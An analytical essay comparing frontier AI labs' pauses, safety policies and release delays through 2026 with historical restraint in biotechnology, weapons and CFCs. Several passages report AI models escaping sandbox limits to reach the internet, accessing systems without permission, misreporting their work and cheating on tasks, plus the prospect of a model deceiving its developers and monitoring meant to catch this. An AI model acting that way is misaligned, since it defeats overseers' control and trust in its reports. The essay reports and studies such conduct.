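In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting nine months. The delay also protected the public less than it seemed to, because two graduate students built and published their own version of the full model in August.

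Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring, months before ChatGPT launched, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up the race. When it released Claude in March 2023, the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller, as Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). A chatbot launched in the summer of 2022 might have won some of the users who went to ChatGPT, although Anthropic was so small that it might have struggled to serve them.

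Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public for even longer, from 2021 until ChatGPT's success pushed it to release Bard in March 2023. Both companies held back for about a year or more, then released a chatbot within four months of a rival's launch. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would have held back at all, so their behaviour looks more like an assurance game. But they may not have known how much money a chatbot could make. Both kept training better models in the meantime.

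### What the companies promised in writing

In 2023, AI developers began to write down when they would hold back. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and promised to stop developing a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. Both have since changed what they would do if a rival didn't stop.

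| Policy | When the company would stop | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its safety measures fall behind its models' capabilities | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model's risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | Nothing |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | As in 2023 | Anthropic may require weaker safeguards |
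| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "critical" capability before OpenAI has adequate safeguards | OpenAI may require weaker safeguards, on certain conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No automatic stop | Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone |

OpenAI's 2025 exception applies only if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so falling behind a rival is not enough. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the rival.

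The reasoning is that once criminals can plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. This is plausible for misuse by outsiders but much less so for loss of control, because a rival's dangerous model does not make OpenAI's own model safer. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception in a footnote six months earlier, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that if it ever used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

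The February 2026 revision went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule was a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast", and an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

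The 2024 policy let Anthropic relax its requirements only after a rival had reached a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, but under the 2026 policy Anthropic has no duty to delay if it believes it isn't in the lead. This is a big change because the leading American companies are often within a few months of each other, so several of them could honestly doubt that they are in front.

Neither company had announced a pause under its original rules before it loosened them, so nobody knows whether they would have followed those rules. Both then delayed training in 2026 without waiting for their rivals, which suggests that the written policies are a poor guide to what the companies will do. In November, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But this new promise is a remark in an essay, and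 it doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind.

### Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Amodei later wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow.

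Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid for its best model. It could evidently afford to, since its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May on sales of its other models. It has since found a way to sell the technology more widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

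This kind of restraint can last because it does little damage to a company's position. Anthropic kept the model, learned from it and could use it in its own research. For the same reason, such restraint doesn't slow the race, and it offers no protection if the developer itself loses control of the model.

The Chinese developer Moonshot couldn't limit access in this way, because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Moonshot instead left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

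With a score of 81 percent, the model is still far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor was, and someone with enough skill could train some of the missing knowledge back in. Giving up that knowledge doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's rank, either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, a month after the weights came out, the model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The case is more interesting as evidence that Chinese developers sometimes pass up an advantage.

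### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI held back more often in 2026 than any other developer is known to have done. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release, and that it was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

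Most of the delays affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. Models learn to work as agents during this stage, but they may also learn to cheat.

| What OpenAI held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its newest models meant for release | August | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | Still on hold on August 18 |
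| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Late September | Until October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 | OpenAI had a successor out by late November |

OpenAI paused some of its training in August even though it trailed its main rival, Anthropic, in sales and its investors wanted faster growth. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed.

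It didn't stop for long, though, and the pause barely affected what it could sell. Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the delay would affect only later ones. By September 11, GPT-6 Astra was on the market. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model was so popular that OpenAI had too few chips to serve everyone and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This demand means that the August pause had not driven customers to competitors.

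The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did. Its new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Liu reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of running monitored models and it had no spare chips, ten weeks of work would take twelve. Over a year, it would lose almost nine weeks, compared with two for the pause. Much of its computing goes to other things, so the real loss is smaller, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

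Meta, a rival of OpenAI, had no intention of slowing down with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. An executive who believes this would see a leading company's pause as a chance to catch up and would feel no obligation to copy it.

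In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a mistake in its security settings and briefly gained limited access to the internet. The company had also found agents exceeding their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont wrote on September 28 that the pause had begun the week before, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted less than two weeks.

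OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. It had barred internet access during frontier training and tightened other controls, but three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI might still have been right to resume, since no system is free of flaws, but an outside evaluator with the power to decide might have waited longer.

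GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but cancelled the release. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

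Those faults would have annoyed paying customers too, since companies don't want an assistant that lies about its work or uses systems without permission. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to skip the model, besides any concern for the public. The successor seems to behave better. Gray Swan, a security company, tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks and found that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of runs, less than any other model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). The result suggests that OpenAI used the extra time well, although cheating isn't the same as deceiving users or exceeding instructions.

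Liu quotes commenters who wondered whether other companies would start using safety to explain disappointing results. OpenAI's cases are more convincing than most because METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident independently. But all these delays followed alarming behaviour by OpenAI's own models, so they are evidence that a developer can stop when it already has a serious problem. Stopping because of a danger that might appear later is harder.

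### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to alignment and other projects. The delay did not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement.

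Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped everything for six weeks, it would lose half its lead. But other research continued, so the true loss is smaller. Ortutay reports that the delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it would be harder, because each extra week would add to the time already lost, and the company would have to explain a second delay to shareholders who showed little concern about the first. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement.

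Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The decision not to release Claude in 2022 fits that description well. The limited release of Mythos fits it partly, since Anthropic gave up sales but kept its technical lead.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other step in November was the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called this a "first small step" and an experiment, and said the company might lengthen the wait over time. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

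The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude. With one wait per generation, and no progress during any of them, the company would gain 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85 kilometres an hour.

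By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two of research that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. So Anthropic has adopted on its own less than a quarter of the delay its chief executive would like every developer to adopt. Häggström considers this indefensible. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

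His figure of 84 days probably overstates the delay to Anthropic's research, as he partly admits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model arrives every three months, the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast. With a 14-day wait, researchers would use the older model about 15 percent of the time, so their average speed would fall from 2 to 1.97 times the speed without AI. Six generations would take about nine days longer than the original 18 months. Even a 90-day wait would add only about two months, because it would mostly just keep researchers one model behind.

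These numbers are invented, and the effect would be larger if each model improved much more on the last. But in this example, the main benefit of a short wait seems to be that Anthropic gets two weeks to study a new model before it starts to shape its successor, rather than the delay itself. If the model has learned to deceive its developers, they have a chance to notice before it writes code for the next one. Reuters reports that Amodei made a similar argument, that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how quickly the tests can find such a problem, and Anthropic will learn more about that after trying the wait a few times.

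### How fast Anthropic was moving

These delays came as progress was speeding up. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research.

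Anthropic's models may not be improving twice as fast at everything, because well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes a set of tests, are easier for AI than deciding what to work on. The published version also leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

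Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates progress. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what current models had already done. Under the 2026 policy, meeting the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop training.

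METR's estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving in October, a month after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. It predates the delay in pretraining, so it can't show that the delay failed, but it helps in judging the size of the steps that followed. A company moving at double speed makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If it stopped all research for six weeks, far more than Anthropic did, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. To return to its earlier pace through pauses alone, it would have to stop research for half of every year.

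## Whether competitors have held back other technologies

Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had transistors. This is a version of an old claim that someone will build whatever people can build. The ethicist quoted in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* considers such claims misleading. One way to test them is to look at past attempts to hold back other technologies that promised money or power.

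### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on the website Verfassungsblog, lists many examples of restraint in technology development. Governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima that was never built.

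Some of Maas's examples don't involve restraint in the face of danger. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and officials' conflicts of interest ended the French hovertrain project. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel much further. The list shows that promising inventions often go unbuilt, which is a weaker claim than saying people can refuse to build dangerous ones.

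The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One of the three cases it has studied is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost about a thousandth as much. Another case is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner.

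AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether anyone could have captured this value. A company that releases a vaccine a month early saves many lives but may not sell more doses. A frontier AI developer has a stronger incentive not to hold back, because customers pay it directly for a better model.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She also argues that AI likely to destroy the world is worthless to its makers, so they have no deep economic incentive to build it. This argument applies only to developers who believe in the danger.

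### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz gave up the experiment after another scientist warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). By 1973, other researchers had found simple ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species.

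In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed".

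The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. They deferred a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the rules be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more.

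The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Moving abroad did little to help researchers avoid such rules, because a European scientific body helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

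Commercial competition soon tested the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. By 1977, several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi quotes an observer in one laboratory who said it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed the clones. The company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building an insulin gene from chemicals, and won the race.

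The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978 because new evidence suggested that the danger was small. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any known harm to public health. The moratorium was meant to be temporary, so its being brief doesn't make it a failure. But it ended before there was much money to be made. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them.

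Self-interest also helped to start the moratorium. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. They could hope that a brief pause would let them write the rules themselves.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

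A survey of 39 countries in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* found that 25 banned human genome editing by law. Four others, including China, relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. After the genome-edited babies were born, several prominent scientists called for a moratorium on heritable editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. They included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had helped develop the editing tool CRISPR.

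Most families lose little from this restraint, because couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that, in the United States, fewer than a dozen births a year involve parents who would pass one of 19 genetic disorders to every embryo. But sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of such couples because of sickle cell disease.

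The large market would be for enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biotech founder Max Berry told the audience that most of them wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing could raise it. If it could, parents might pay a great deal, and countries might fear falling behind.

Several startups are already pursuing gene-edited babies despite the ban. In the United States, Congress maintains the ban by adding a passage of about 100 words to spending bills each year that stops regulators from considering trials. Rob Stein's NPR report *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) describes one startup, Origin Genomics, that hopes to prove the benefits outweigh the risks. Berry suggested that a well-funded team could go abroad and implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months.

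Cheating would be hard to detect, since a gene-edited child looks like any other. Several foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans before he announced the births, and none of them stopped him.

In May 2025, three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give the lack of medical need as their first reason for waiting. One of the three organisations represents companies that treat patients after birth. These companies would lose nothing from a moratorium, and another scandal could damage their business.

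### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Bill Joy wanted to copy this decision. The weapons had military value. After a test near a Pacific atoll in 1968, the American military calculated that a single weapon spraying a toxin could cause 30 percent casualties across 2,400 square kilometres.

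But the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were more predictable and a better deterrent. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy, so a powerful country had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from developing them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, took effect in March 1975. It has 188 parties but no system for verifying compliance (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared to make anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons.

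In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989, a senior scientist defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years.

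Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main civilian organisation, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same until he inspected American sites in 1991. The United States had made a large public sacrifice but failed to convince its rival, partly because nobody could check whether it was real.

The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, even after learning of the Soviet one, because its security didn't depend on matching the Soviets. Imperiale and Casadevall add that in the first 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may partly explain this, but so does the difficulty of controlling a weapon that can infect the attacker's own population.

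### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science but promised to stop making them if the evidence became convincing. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while other uses continued to grow.

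In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, days after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was disappearing over populated areas too.

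DuPont also had commercial reasons to support worldwide limits on CFCs. Substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal, and American rules alone would have helped foreign producers. Worldwide limits removed both problems. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it would have lost little if that expectation had been wrong.

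The Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy decision for governments. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, Cass Sunstein cites American estimates that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, the United States was better off holding back, regardless of what other countries did.

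Poorer countries had less to gain from giving up CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol gave them other reasons to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and a fund set up in 1990 paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations has now joined.

In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC were roughly 13,000 tonnes higher than before about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. This violation of the ban probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

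### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in a *Science* paper, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that kill other bacteria could not infect it. It might spread like an invasive species and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

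Some of the signatories had been trying to build mirror cells, including Adamala, who gave up that work. The commercial loss from not building mirror bacteria looks small. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make some of these molecules without living cells, though mirror bacteria might one day make them more cheaply. The signatories wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

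Nobody is known to have abandoned this restraint in the two years since. This is weak evidence, though, because in 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and the restraint won't really be tested until someone can build one.

### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Who would have profited | What restraint cost | Could others detect cheating? | Substitute | How long restraint held |
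|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, later drug companies | Seven months' delay, then extra precautions | Sometimes, through colleagues | Safer bacteria and artificial genes | Seven months, then strict rules until late 1978 |
| Embryo editing | Clinics, startups and some parents | Little for most couples, a lot for a few | Rarely | Embryo testing | Until 2018, and again since He's experiments |
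| Biological weapons | Armed forces | A cheap weapon of mass destruction | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Since 1969 in the United States, never in the Soviet Union |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | New chemicals and equipment | Yes, but it took years | Other chemicals | Since 1989, with some cheating |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly drug companies | Some future research | Unclear | Chemical synthesis | Since 2024, but nobody can build one yet |

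All five technologies had at least a partial substitute, so holding back meant giving up less. Restraint also started while few people could cheat. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and only a small number of laboratories could combine genes in 1974 or were working towards mirror cells in 2024.

Penalties also mattered. The NIH could cut off a laboratory's funding, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that had not joined, and He Jiankui went to prison. The worst violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no comparable penalty.

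Good monitoring seems to matter less when cheating brings little reward. Few scientists wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so weak monitoring was usually enough. The Soviet Union badly wanted biological weapons, and weak monitoring let it build them for years.

### Were these technologies ever attractive?

A sceptic can reply that these cases were selected by their outcome. On this view, people gave up technologies they didn't much want, and historians later called it restraint. Somebody would have built any technology that was valuable enough, so it would never have appeared on Maas's list.

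Maas answers that memory is also biased in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they rejected. When a government turns down a promising weapon because of its risks, people later assume that it could never have worked. He therefore considers his list a low estimate.

Several of the technologies were attractive. CFCs were already profitable, recombinant DNA created an industry, and the Soviet Union would not have employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons it thought worthless. So the claim that people always build whatever is valuable is false, at least over periods of decades. No evidence could refute the weaker claim that every technology will arrive eventually.

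The sceptic is right on a narrower point, that competitors in these five cases never gave up a large prize for decades when they had no good substitute. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was brief, CFC producers had other chemicals to sell, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons. Nobody yet knows how to win a large prize from embryo editing or mirror life.

The other cases that AI Impacts studied only partly fill this gap. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, but both countries could burn coal and gas instead. Geoengineering has no cheap substitute. Its opponents succeeded partly by discouraging research early, and AI Impacts doubts that this would work for AI, in which many people have already built careers.

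### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Much more money is at stake in AI than in any of the five cases. DuPont gave up a product that brought in 2 percent of its revenue, whereas Anthropic earns nearly all of its revenue from its models. AI companies have sometimes held back even when doing so hurt them, but so far only for weeks or months, or by limiting who could use a model.

There are still only a few frontier developers, about as many as there were large CFC producers. A few companies also make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments could put pressure on suppliers, much as the NIH did on laboratories through their funding. The field will become less concentrated if training becomes cheaper, and the Chinese developers already work with far less money.

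Large training runs are partly visible because they need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see these buildings. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on how much a developer trains by counting its buildings and chips, but they would have to look inside to find out what it was training. Biological weapons laboratories posed a similar problem, because their equipment could also make vaccines.

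AI doesn't have the kind of substitute that CFCs had, because a developer can't keep its customers with last year's model. A substitute would be an equally capable model that its maker can reliably control. A company that knew how to build one would have the same reason to support a ban on other models that DuPont had to support a ban on CFCs. Alignment research could therefore make restraint easier to agree on, as well as making models safer, but nobody has yet shown that such a model is possible.

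Frontier AI also leaves less room for mistakes. AI Impacts notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. The world took about five years to expose the illegal CFC emissions and could tolerate that delay. In AI, a violation hidden for even half a year could change who was ahead.
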